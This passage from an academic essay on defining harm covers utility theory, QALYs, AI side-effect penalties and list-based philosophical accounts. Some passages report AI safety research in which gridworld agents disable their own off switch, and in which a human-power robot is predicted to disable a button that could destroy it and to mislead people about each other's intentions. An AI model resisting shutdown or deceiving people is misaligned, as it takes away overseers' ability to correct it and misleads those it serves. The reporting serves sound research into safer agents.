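| More weight on comfort | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

One doctor gives her a drug that stops the pain but suppresses her hearing. Later, another doctor switches her to a drug that restores her hearing but brings the pain back slightly worse than before. Each doctor's act is a harm under only one of the two functions, so neither counts as a harm under the unanimity rule. Yet under both functions she ends up 0.05 worse off than when she started. One could assess the two acts together, as Feit does for groups of events, but someone must then decide which acts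 to group.

The opposite policy is to count an act as harmful if it is harmful under at least one reasonable function. Prescribing the first drug would then count as harmful even if almost every patient wanted it, so a doctor determined to avoid all harm could not prescribe it.

Both policies need a limit on which utility functions are reasonable. If a function that gives every outcome the same utility counts as reasonable, then under the unanimity rule nothing is ever a harm. To exclude that function, somebody has to judge that some outcomes are better for people than others, which is a judgement about welfare. The judgement may be modest, such as that a healthy life is better than an early death, and people with quite different values can share it.

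### Whose ranking?

Beckers and colleagues usually take the utility function to be that of the person who may have been harmed, but they don't require this. They suggest that one might instead use the parent's idea of utility to decide whether a parent harms a child by refusing to give her ice cream. Suppose the child assigns a utility of 1 to getting ice cream and 0.4 to going without it, while the parent assigns them 0.6 and 0.8. If giving the ice cream is the default action, refusing harms the child by 0.6 using her utilities and benefits her by 0.2 using the parent's.

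The parent's figures may be an estimate of what is good for the child, in which case they concern the same thing as the child's figures and may be more accurate. But if the parent prefers a refusal because ice cream makes a mess of the car, the figures represent the parent's own interests, and using them would hide a harm to the child.

The person who acts may not know the relevant ranking. A doctor may prescribe a drug that causes a slight tremor without knowing that the patient is a violinist. His ignorance does not reduce the harm to her, though it may affect whether he is to blame.

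People's preferences can also rest on mistakes. Someone may prefer a lifelong limp to an operation because he wrongly believes that most patients die in surgery. A better causal model can correct this error about probabilities without changing how he values a limp, a recovery or death.

The case is different if he expects life with an artificial leg to be barely better than death because he has never met anyone who has one. He may give that outcome a utility of 0.1 now and 0.8 once he knows more. If this is the injury that action B causes, B's expected harm is 0.27 on his present preferences and 0.06 on his informed ones, so the less harmful action changes from A to B.

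Informed preferences seem a better guide to welfare, since a choice based on a false picture of the result may not benefit the person who makes it. But informed preferences are often hypothetical. We can't observe what a patient would prefer if he understood life with an artificial leg, so a definition of harm that uses informed preferences requires a second counterfactual, in addition to what would have happened under the default action. People who have an artificial leg can provide some evidence, although they may differ from him in other ways.

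People with disabilities tend to rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect, partly because they have adapted. Suppose a surgeon's mistake leaves a woman deaf. Before the operation she would have given deafness a utility of 0.6, where full health is 1, and a few years later she gives it 0.9. The harm is 0.4 by the earlier figure and 0.1 by the later one. The later figure may be more accurate if she originally underestimated how well deaf people live. If she has merely lowered her expectations, using it would treat the surgeon's mistake as less harmful because she coped well.

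Even people with full information might disagree about someone's welfare, because theories differ about what welfare is. Suppose a drug relieves a poet's chronic melancholy but also ends her wish to write. With a placebo, she would have remained unhappy but finished a book she cared about more than her own comfort. The following figures are invented, but each row fits a recognisable view of what makes a life go well.

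| What makes her life go well | With the placebo | With the drug | Verdict on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and freedom from pain | 0.4 | 0.8 | Benefit |
| Satisfying the desires she had before treatment | 0.7 | 0.3 | Harm |
| Satisfying the desires she has at the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | Benefit |
| Enjoyment and achievement, with equal weight | 0.6 | 0.6 | Neither |

Averaging the rows would not settle the matter, because we have no reason to think that 0.1 in the first row represents as much welfare as 0.1 in the second. More evidence about the drug would not help either, because all four rows assume the same effects. The theories would nearly always agree about a broken leg, because it hurts, frustrates the person's plans and keeps them from things worth doing. The unanimity rule therefore works best for ordinary injuries and worst for drugs or technologies that change what people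 want.

### Asking people for numbers

Health economists have spent decades estimating utilities of the kind these definitions require. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a state that someone considers worse than death has a negative value. Ten years in a state worth 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. Richens and colleagues would measure the harm of multiple sclerosis in QALYs.

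Researchers obtain the values in several ways.

- **Standard gamble.** The respondent chooses between living in a certain state of health and taking a gamble that gives full health with probability *p* and immediate death otherwise. The researcher varies *p* until the respondent is indifferent, and that value of *p* is the utility of the state.
- **Time trade-off.** The respondent compares ten years in the state with a shorter time in full health. If six healthy years seem just as good, the utility is 0.6.
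- **Rating scale.** The respondent marks the state on a line that runs from the worst imaginable health to the best.

A standard gamble gives exactly the quantity *u* in the example of actions A and B. A rating scale is easier to answer, but people don't have to give anything up when they use it, so it is less clear that equal distances on the line represent equal differences in welfare.

Standard gambles tend to give higher values than time trade-offs for the same state. Researchers commonly attribute this to people's reluctance to risk death. If a gamble gave an injury a utility of 0.75 and a time trade-off gave it 0.6, the expected harm of action B would be 0.075 by the first method and 0.12 by the second. Since A's expected harm is 0.1, the choice of method would determine which action counted as less harmful.

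Part of the difficulty is that choices between risks depend on how people treat probabilities as well as on how they value outcomes. The driving example shows how hard it is to separate the two. Beckers and colleagues gave death a utility of −1,000,000, so they could explain people's preference for driving at the speed limit only by assuming that drivers ignore the small risk of death.

If death had a utility of −100,000, the expected harm of driving at the limit would be only 0.05, compared with 0.1 for driving slowly, so driving at the limit would be less harmful without any adjustment to the probabilities. Driving slowly becomes less harmful only when the utility of death is below about −200,000. People may therefore prefer the limit either because they ignore the risk of death or because they have weighed it and accept it. A policymaker would respond differently in each case, since drivers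 who ignore the risk may need protection, while those who have weighed it may have good reason to object to a slower car.

Researchers must also decide whom to ask. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, prefers values from the general public to values from patients. Members of the public pay for the service and may need treatment themselves. But most of them have not experienced the conditions, so this choice favours their expectations over the judgements of people who have adapted to them.

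QALYs also rely on a convention to compare different people's welfare. A year in full health counts the same for everyone, and a given state of health has the same value whoever is in it. A violinist and an accountant who each lose a finger lose the same number of QALYs if they have the same life expectancy, although the violinist may lose her career. The convention is defensible in a public health service, which may have good reason not to favour patients with demanding ambitions, but it can be a badly wrong measure of the harm to a particular person.

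An AI system that plans treatment needs such numbers in advance. Richens and colleagues sketch a system for major depression that learns by maximising a reward, which takes the place of the utility function. The system is penalised whenever a patient's reward falls below what the standard treatment, its default, would have achieved. If designers base the reward on days out of hospital, the system will count a patient who stays at home in despair as unharmed, even if its causal model is accurate.

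### Weights from a community

Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, studies a similar problem in a mathematical model of AI governance. Villagers can take their wishes to either of two genies, which represent two kinds of AI system. One maximises the wisher's approval. The other refuses, modifies or grants each wish according to which option does least harm. The model divides harm into greed, ego, aggression and deceit, a classification it takes from Jain ethics, and gives each a weight. The score of an action is

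harm score = Σ (weight × amount of harm of that kind)

The second genie's choice never scores higher than refusing the wish or granting it as asked. But this guarantee uses the audit's own weights, which Lewis-Sandy says need calibrating to the community's values, for instance through surveys, public deliberation or people's choices.

A small example with two kinds of harm shows why. Suppose that, compared with granting wishes as asked, the second genie's choices reduce the harm from deceit by 2 units but increase the harm from greed by 3. If the audit gives deceit a weight of 1 and greed a weight of 0.2, harm falls by

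(1 × 2) − (0.2 × 3) = 1.4

If the community gives both a weight of 1, harm rises by 1. The audit therefore certifies an improvement even though the community is worse off by its own standards.

Lewis-Sandy measures the disagreement as the angle between the two sets of weights and derives a critical angle beyond which this can happen. In the example, the critical angle is about 22 degrees and the actual angle is about 34 degrees. Small errors can also accumulate if the genie modifies a wish many times before acting.

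In the model, a misaligned genie of this kind spreads only if it is much more useful to individual wishers than its rival. Once everyone uses it, nothing in the model corrects the weights, because the villagers have no other genie to compare it with. These theoretical results depend on strong assumptions about how people learn from each other, though the arithmetic of the mismatch does not depend on those assumptions. Lewis-Sandy did not elicit weights from any real community.

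The model defines welfare as harm averted, which appears to reverse the usual definition of harm as lost welfare. The weights still require the judgements that this reversal might have avoided. Choosing them means deciding how much deceit is as bad as a given amount of greed, which requires cardinal information. Averaging them across villagers also assumes that one villager's weight is comparable with another's.

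In the model, the weights represent how much villagers care about harm to others in the community. Even if perfectly calibrated, they may differ greatly from how bad the harm is for its victims. If most villagers cared little about a minority whose land their wishes used up, the community's average weight on greed would be low. An audit that matched that average exactly would give little weight to the minority's losses, however much worse off the minority became.

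## Can harm be defined as change or lost options instead?

Suppose designers reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot will knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designers could add a rule about vases, but they can't list everything the robot should leave alone.

Some AI safety researchers have tried to solve this problem with impact measures, which penalise a system according to how much it changes the world or the options available in it. These measures do not depend on whether a change is good for anyone, so if one of them could identify harm, nobody would need to rank outcomes by welfare to do so.

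Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give such penalties a general form:

total reward = *r* − β*d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the robot has brought about, and *s*′ is the baseline, which is what computer scientists call a default. The function *d* measures how far *s* departs from *s*′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A robot can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette is greater than the penalty.

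### Counting the states still within reach

Krakovna and colleagues measure *d* by relative reachability, the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*; *y*) is 1 if the robot can get from state *x* to state *y* in any number of steps, and 0 if it can't. Another version gives less credit for slower routes. If the model has *n* states, then

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*n*) Σ max{0, *R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*)}

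where the sum runs over every state *y*. This has the same shape as the harm formula of Richens and colleagues, with reachability in place of utility.

Researchers usually test such measures in gridworlds, which are simulated boards of squares. A simple board might have squares A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them. A robot starts in A, its goal is C, and a vase stands in B. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 50 when it first reaches the goal, and breaks the vase if it enters B.

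A state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. With the vase whole, the robot can be in any square except B, which gives five states. With the vase broken, it can be in any of the six squares, so there are 11 states altogether. The penalty works out as follows:

1. If the robot stands still in A, it can still reach all 11 states.
2. If it moves to B, it breaks the vase and can reach only the six states with a broken vase.
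3. The penalty for that move is therefore (11 − 6)/11 = 5/11, or about 0.45.
4. Moving on from B to C rules out nothing further, so the penalty is 0.
5. On the route through D, E and F, all 11 states stay within reach, so the penalty is 0 throughout.

| Route | Moves | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 2 | 0.45β | 48 − 0.45β |
| Through D, E and F | 4 | 0 | 46 |

The robot goes around the vase if β is above 4.4. Its designers don't have to specify that vases are valuable, but they must choose β, supply a model of the room and decide which facts count as part of a state.

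The example compares each move with standing still for that one step, a comparison called the stepwise inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show how simpler baselines can give a robot bad incentives. In one of their gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be reached again once the diner eats it. In another, the robot earns 50 points for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, many versions of the penalty lead it to collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed.

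With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided both faults in results averaged over 20 runs. It also passed a test in which the robot had to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. A cruder measure, which depends only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, failed that test. This measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible move, so the penalty is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

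Even these tests relied on a judgement about which effects were bad. The robot had no access to the designers' performance score, but Krakovna and colleagues used that score to select the best of eight values of β for each penalty in each gridworld.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation. Their robot has its main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but must remain able to pursue. Let *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the robot could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then devoted itself to that goal. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

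λ × Σ |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, not harm aversion as in earlier sections. The penalty uses absolute values, so it counts gains in ability as well as losses.

In the gridworld above, suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step that begins with the vase whole, and each later step is worth 0.9 times the one before. If the robot stands still, it can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10. If it moves into B, it collects only 1, so the penalty is 9/10 of λ. If the auxiliary goal instead rewards a broken vase, the robot can collect 9 points by moving into B immediately, or 8.1 by waiting one step first. The penalty for moving immediately is 0.9/8.1, or about 0.11 of λ. The penalty for the same move is therefore about eight times as large under the first auxiliary goal as under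 the second.

Turner and colleagues didn't choose auxiliary goals that favoured the right behaviour. They generated 30 at random for each trial and tested the method in five gridworlds:

| What the robot should avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapping a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person who is walking | Fails | Passes | Passes |
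| Disabling its own off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, which was tested with the older baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. Their own method passed the off-switch test only when the robot had a perfect model of its surroundings. A version that learned by trial and error disabled the switch at the usual setting of λ.

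### A cure, a burn and a locked door

We can keep this model and change what it describes. Square B now holds a patient with a painful chronic disease, and the robot carries a medicine that will permanently cure her if the robot enters B. She is ill in five states and well in six. The penalty for curing her is 5/11, the same as for breaking the vase.

Attainable utility preservation penalises the cure by 0.9λ if the auxiliary goal rewards her illness. Even if the goal rewards her health, the penalty is 0.11λ, because curing her now makes more health attainable than curing her one step later. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because a robot that faces shutdown gains ability by avoiding it, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from escaping correction. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalising gains can also hinder desirable change.

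If doctors make curing her the robot's task, the reward can outweigh either penalty. But if the robot is carrying the medicine while on some other errand and β is 10, it will take a longer route to avoid curing her.

Conversely, these measures can give little or no penalty to a painful injury. Suppose the robot spills hot tea on a man's hand, which hurts badly for a day and then heals completely. Most people would say that the robot harmed him, but the simplest version of relative reachability gives no penalty, because every state the robot could have reached before is still reachable. Attainable utility preservation penalises the burn only as far as some auxiliary goal depends on the man's hand.

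Some lost options matter to nobody. A robot that burns a box of mouldy food makes every state containing that food unreachable, so it receives a penalty even though no one is worse off.

Suppose, finally, that a robot locks a woman in her room and keeps the key. The robot could let her out at any time, so it can still reach every state, and the simplest version again gives no penalty. The measure misses her imprisonment because it counts the robot's options and not hers.

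### Measuring people's options

A different approach, which began before either of these penalties, asks what people can do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They argue that nobody can simply give a robot the concept of harm, since even lawyers dispute what it covers. They propose that robots should instead use empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses:

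empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is the agent's actions, *S* is what it senses at a chosen later time, and *I* is the information that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A woman who can go to any of eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and if a robot locks her in one room, her empowerment falls to zero.

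The robot can compare its possible actions by how much empowerment each leaves her, so it does not need a baseline. Its designers must still specify which actions she can take, what she can sense and how far ahead to look. Salge and Polani illustrate the idea with simple proof-of-principle scenarios and call it a heuristic, not a complete account of ethical behaviour.

Krakovna and colleagues object that empowerment depends on how many states an agent can reach, not which ones. If the robot blocks the woman's way to her garden but opens a broom cupboard, she can still reach eight places, so her empowerment is still 3 bits.

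Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring goals into the measure. Let *V*(*s*, *g*) be the probability that a person in state *s* would achieve goal *g* if they had it, allowing for mistakes, social norms and what other people and the robot would do. The person's power is

*W*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *V*(*s*, *g*)<sup>ζ</sup>

where the sum covers all the goals the person might have. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The robot tries to increase power over time for everyone in its model, with extra weight on those who have least.

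They tested this in a gridworld where a locked door separated a simulated person from a green square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way. This is good evidence that a robot can help someone without being told what she wants. But the robot could affect only where she could go, and it had no way to hurt her.

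In a theoretical successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive most of the measure from axioms. They contrast it with the earlier impact measures, which concern what the agent can do rather than what people can do. They also mention that a designer could use human power as a constraint, for example by forbidding the robot to let that power fall below its starting level, which would make the starting state the baseline.

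The new measure detects the locked door, and it usually counts a cure as a gain, since illness stops people doing things. But it can fail to distinguish causing pain from preventing it. Suppose the model includes only two goals, being in pain and being free from it, and a man can achieve either, since he could always hurt himself. He has 1 bit of power. An injury that left him in permanent pain would make one goal unachievable and reduce his power to zero, and so would a treatment that made pain impossible.

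Losing an unwanted option also reduces power as much as losing a precious one. If the woman with eight goals she can reach with certainty loses one, her power falls from 3 bits to log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, whether the lost goal was visiting the broom cupboard or visiting her children.

| Case | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | Human power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cure | Penalty | Penalty | Usually a gain |
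| Painful burn that heals | None | Depends on the auxiliary goals | No loss, unless pain limits what he can do |
| Mouldy food destroyed | Penalty | Depends on the auxiliary goals | A loss if someone could have used it for a goal |
| Woman locked in, robot has the key | None | Small | Large loss |

Heitzig and Potham discuss a pill that causes a permanent coma. They assume that a person in a coma can achieve only one goal, staying alive. With their example settings, the robot would provide the pill only if the chance of the person taking it were below about one in a million. That caution is sensible for a healthy person. But a dying patient whose pain nobody can relieve may ask for deep sedation until she dies, and under their measure this would be the same kind of loss, however much she was suffering.

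### How values return

Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so the penalty for an action depends on how finely the modeller divides the states, even when the action's effect is the same. Suppose the model of the sick patient records ten stages of her disease, among which she moves back and forth, and only one state of health. She is then ill in 50 states and well in six, and the penalty for curing her rises from 0.45 to 50/56, or 0.89. If the model instead records one state of illness and ten levels of fitness after recovery, the penalty falls to 5/65, or 0.08.

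The choice of variables also determines whether the burn counts. If the model records whether the man has ever been burned, the spilled tea permanently rules out some states and incurs a penalty. But a model could also record whether he has ever tasted coffee, and then serving him his first cup would incur a penalty too. To include the first variable and leave out the second, a designer needs some idea of what matters to the man.

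Krakovna and colleagues point out that people value being able to reach some states much more than others. They suggest weighting each state, with weights the system could learn from human feedback. If the states in which the patient is ill have a weight of zero, the cure carries no penalty, while states with an unbroken vase can keep their weight. This corrects the verdict because someone has judged that her illness is not worth preserving, and the obvious reason for that judgement is that she is better off without it.

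Weighting goals has the same effect. Heitzig and Potham consider giving more weight to more plausible human goals, and in 2026 they suggest that the robot could gradually learn which goals people actually have. Visiting her children would then count for more than visiting the cupboard, and the measure would come closer to a desire theory of welfare.

A definition based on options must also specify whose options count. The 2025 paper acknowledges that it may be difficult to decide who counts as human, and its formula gives no weight to animals. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will give up resources to avoid killing animals when their instructions conflict with the animals' interests. A measure of human power would count those deaths only if they affected what people could do.

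Even among humans, someone must decide how to trade one person's options against another's. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version, a parameter ξ controls this. If ξ is 1 and two people each have a single either-or choice, no number of extra options for one can justify leaving the other with no choice. If ξ is 2, even unlimited extra options for three such people cannot justify it. Heitzig and Potham call ξ and the measure's other parameters "normative", and their axioms do not fix the value of ξ.

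As with the reversed utilities, causal facts alone are not enough to distinguish harm from benefit. With equal weights, relative reachability depends only on which states can lead to which, and that pattern can be the same for a change that ruins someone's life and one that saves it.

### A cautious proxy

The designers of impact measures can reply that they were not trying to define harm. Turner and colleagues imagine a factory robot that is given faulty instructions and breaks an expensive machine. Its designers can correct the instructions the next morning, but the machine is already broken. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue many goals is more likely to be able to pursue the right one once someone specifies it. The penalty is meant to keep mistakes correctable, so it can be useful even if it sometimes discourages a harmless action.

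They also have some evidence that this works without a welfare function. In their experiments, five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate. If the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another, a designer would need a huge number of random goals before finding one that protected it. Many serious harms to people also close off many kinds of options. A fire that destroys a workshop, for example, prevents almost anything anyone might have wanted to do there.

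This evidence comes from gridworlds, simulated environments made of a few squares, which the researchers designed to reveal particular faults. Krakovna and colleagues say that their exact measure is impractical in anything more complex, because it compares every pair of states. They present their method as a necessary part of a solution to side effects. The baseline can also fail in ordinary situations. If a driverless car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so a penalty that compares its actions with doing nothing would not discourage it from spilling coffee on a passenger.

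More recent work applies penalties to larger systems but also specifies more about what is bad. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting the weight of the penalty while the system runs. This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone must first specify which outcomes are undesirable.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. In cases designed as traps, the penalty reduced the share of favours that harmed that team from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also made the agents less helpful, cutting the share of favours they granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Automatic reports of the errors the agents' work had caused did better. The more effective kind of report reduced the harmful share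 to 20.7 per cent and raised the share of favours granted to 87 per cent. The results are encouraging for penalties in general, but they do not support a value-free measure of harm, because the researchers decided in advance who could be harmed and penalised that harm.

Human-power measures have had less testing and could create new dangers. Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. The robot might also mislead people about each other's intentions if that increased their power overall. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

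*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to evaluate how well an agent has performed. A constraint can tolerate many false alarms if they are easy to resolve. For example, a hospital could reasonably make its robot ask permission before doing anything irreversible, even though it would sometimes ask before curing someone, because a nurse could simply say yes.

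False alarms matter much more if the hospital uses the same number to decide whether a patient has suffered harm. The cured woman would have a claim against the hospital, and the man with the burned hand would not. To get both cases right, the hospital would need to know that her recovery made her life better and that his pain made his life worse.

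## Can a list of injuries, a right or a refusal stand in for welfare?

A hospital could define harm with a list that includes burns, diseases and deaths. It could then record a cure as a success and a burned hand as an injury without assessing how good each patient's life was. Other proposals define harm as a condition that conflicts with a person's will, or as interference with what is hers.

Molly Gardner's *What Is Harming?* (2021) uses two terms from Victor Tadros. The "measure" of harm is the relation between an act and the harm, which is the subject of the disputes about causes and defaults. The "currency" of harm is what the act interferes with. Gardner argues that the currency is well-being, while the proposals in this section replace it with a list of injuries, a person's will or a right.

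### Bad states and people who would not have existed

In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman (2009) holds that one person harms another by causing "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability, or death". This is a sufficient condition, so other things may be harms too. On her non-comparative account, these states are bad in themselves, whether or not the person would otherwise have been better off.

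On Harman's account, a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient, because the cut causes pain. Harman accepts this, but thinks the operation is permissible because it prevents greater harm. She also thinks surgery is a last resort because it harms the patient.

In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) also imagines a man whose years in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding so much that his life went better overall. She argues that the imprisonment still harmed him. A defender of the counterfactual account can agree that it harmed him in many respects, though not on balance. The case better supports the claim that an overall benefit does not excuse such treatment than the claim that harm involves no comparison.

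The account is most useful for people who would not have existed without the act. In Harman's main example, a woman has a temporary condition that will cause any child she conceives now to be blind. If she waits three months, she can conceive a child who will see. Most people think she should wait, and that the reason has to do with the blind child. But that child is no worse off than if she had waited, because he would then never have existed, and his life is worth living. The difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such acts is the non-identity problem.

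This problem affects both formal definitions. Suppose the child's life has a utility of 60, a sighted life would have 70, and non-existence counts as 0. With waiting as the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of max{0, 0 − 60} = 0 and a benefit of 60. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the child is not harmed even if the default utility is set at 70, because condition H2 requires an outcome that would have been better for this child, and there is none. If non-existence has no value, not even 0, neither calculation can be done.

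Blindness is a disability, so on Harman's account the woman harms her child. She also gives him everything good in his life, so Harman has to explain why this does not justify the harm. Harman answers that the benefits give no reason to conceive now, since another child would receive similar benefits if the woman waited. That leaves a strong reason against causing blindness and only a weak reason against waiting.

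A second case concerns a lax nuclear waste policy that would be convenient now but would give many people cancer in several hundred years. The policy would also change who has which job and who meets whom, so those people would not exist under a stricter one. Suppose the lax policy leads to 11 million future people, of whom 100,000 develop cancer, and the strict one leads to 10 million. The good in the extra million lives may outweigh the bad in the cancers, but Harman denies that this makes causing the cancers permissible. In the later paper, she adds that real planners would not know which policy leads to more people. They should therefore think there is about an even chance that the lax policy leads to fewer people and is clearly wrong, which she considers enough reason to reject it.

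People disagree more about a woman with a permanent condition that would make any child she had deaf. Harman's explanation is that the benefits of life can justify causing harms only below some threshold, and people disagree about whether deafness falls below it. Harman places a year of agony above the threshold, however good the rest of the child's life would be.

We can use the list to identify harms without a utility function, but we need something like one to justify surgery or to place deafness relative to the threshold. We must know that the surgery prevents a greater harm, and how bad deafness is.

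Harman also relies on comparisons with what would otherwise have happened when she considers the size of a harm. Deafening a hearing child seems worse than conceiving a deaf one, and she explains this by saying that the first act also deprives the child of a life with hearing. She therefore disagrees with Derek Parfit about two medical programmes, each of which would prevent 1,000 cases of a disability. One treats women who are already pregnant, and the other screens women before conception, so that different children are born. Parfit thought it made no difference which programme we chose, while Harman thinks the first prevents worse harm. She appeals to what the same children would otherwise have suffered, which is the kind of comparison the list was supposed to avoid.

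### People who remain well off

The lottery winner robbed of half the prize is a problem for anyone who treats a list of bad states as complete. She is still rich and healthy, and if she hasn't noticed the theft, she isn't upset. Rabenberg gives the similar cases of a billionaire who loses $1,000 and a genius whose intelligence falls to average after a brain injury. Harman can reply that her list gives only a sufficient condition for harm, but then something else must explain why these people are harmed.

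Seana Shiffrin, who defends a different non-comparative account, denies that an accidental loss of $1,000 harms a billionaire. Unruh objects that this makes compensation hard to explain. People can often claim compensation for losing something they had, but usually not for merely failing to receive a benefit. If a professor who loses some of her intelligence has suffered no harm, her claim to compensation needs another basis.

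One could set a higher threshold for people who are used to more. Rabenberg considers giving each component of well-being an "acceptability threshold" that depends on the person's projects and stage of life. Setting these thresholds separately for each person would require detailed knowledge of what is good for that person.

A list of bad states can also class an improvement as a harm. A surgeon who gives a blind patient dim vision causes an impaired condition. Harman replies that it depends on how the operation works. If a laser repairs the retina but damages the nerves behind it, the surgeon causes the remaining impairment and so harms the patient, though justifiably. If the surgeon instead removes part of a film that covers the retina, the remaining impairment was already there, so she did not cause it.

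This reply creates a new difficulty. Suppose an attacker hits a man who already has poor eyesight, and the blow makes his eyesight worse. By the same reasoning, the attacker has not caused him to be impaired, because he was impaired already. To cover this case, Harman suggests a further condition, that one harms a person by causing a bad state rather than a better one. Applying that condition requires ranking the two states.

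Death is also hard to place on the list because, as Johansson and Risberg point out, a painless killing normally leaves nobody in a bad state. Harman lists death separately, which correctly counts it as a harm but doesn't explain why it belongs with pain and disease. The loss of good years would explain this, but only by comparing the person's life with a longer one.

Unruh's hybrid account begins from a formula that combines a threshold with a comparison. If *W* is a person's welfare, *T* a fixed threshold and *C* a comparative baseline, the person suffers harm if and only if

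*W* < *T* or *W* < *C*

In the version she defends, *T* is the neutral point between a good condition and a bad one, and the comparison is with the person's earlier well-being. Someone born with a painful disease is below the threshold, and the professor is below her earlier level. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg object that the account misclassifies temporary benefits and fails to count death as a harm. Unruh has since defended it against both criticisms. The account handles more cases than a list of bad states, but both the threshold and the comparison refer to welfare.

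### Losing a basic good

Matthew Hanser defines suffering harm as an event rather than a state. As Rabenberg describes it, the simplest kind of harm is losing a "basic good", such as vision or intelligence. A second kind is being prevented from gaining one. A third occurs when something that would have prevented such a loss is itself prevented, as when someone holds back a guard who would have stopped an attacker from breaking your arm. Further layers of prevention can be added without limit.

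The genius now suffers harm, because she loses intelligence. The blind patient gains some sight, so the surgeon does not cause a loss. The lottery winner's case is less clear, since money may be only a means to basic goods.

Rabenberg objects to counting every prevented gain as a harm. In one of his examples, a dying patient whose left little finger is paralysed can take one of two pills. The first would leave him unable to walk but able to move the finger perfectly. The second would cure him completely, except that moving the finger would hurt slightly. He asks for the second pill and gets it. This prevents him from gaining painless use of the finger, so he suffers a harm on Hanser's account, which Rabenberg finds absurd.

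He proposes instead that preventing a gain harms people only if it leaves them poorly off in the respect concerned. On this view, someone who warms a room harms Bob if the warmth makes his cold last another day, but not if it stops a pill from turning a healthy Bob into a bodybuilder. The distinction is attractive, but to use it we need to know what counts as being poorly off.

Lee's *In Defense of the State-Based Account of Harming* argues that an event counts as suffering harm only because it puts someone in a harmed state, and that Hanser's account is therefore at best a version of the state-based view Hanser rejects. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser considers people who would not otherwise have existed. He asks whether an account that explains how a risky energy policy harms the people it later exposes to radiation can also cover parents who conceive a disabled child. Unlike people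 who lose their health to radiation, a child blind from conception has not lost sight, because the child never had it.

According to Hanser, basic goods are roughly those that make possible many of the components of a reasonably happy life. A doctor can test a patient's sight without knowing what the patient wants from life. But sight is on the list, and the ability to wiggle one's ears is not, because sight contributes far more to human lives. The list therefore depends on a judgement about welfare, even though the doctor does not have to repeat that judgement to use it.

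### Lists in law and engineering

Standards and laws often define harm with a list so that many people can apply them consistently. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of technical standards on safety, defines harm as "injury or damage to the health of people" or damage to property or the environment. An engineer can apply this definition to a burned hand or a cracked wall without asking about anyone's preferences. But when the robot locks the woman in her room, the definition counts this as harm only if it damages her health.

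The American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts summarise American common law for judges and lawyers. The second Restatement distinguishes an injury, "the invasion of any legally protected interest", from a harm, a "loss or detriment in fact of any kind". A trespasser who damages nothing therefore causes an injury but no harm. This general definition of harm is close to a welfare comparison, because a detriment must be bad for someone. For bodily harm, the third Restatement gives a list: "physical injury, illness, disease, impairment of bodily function, and death".

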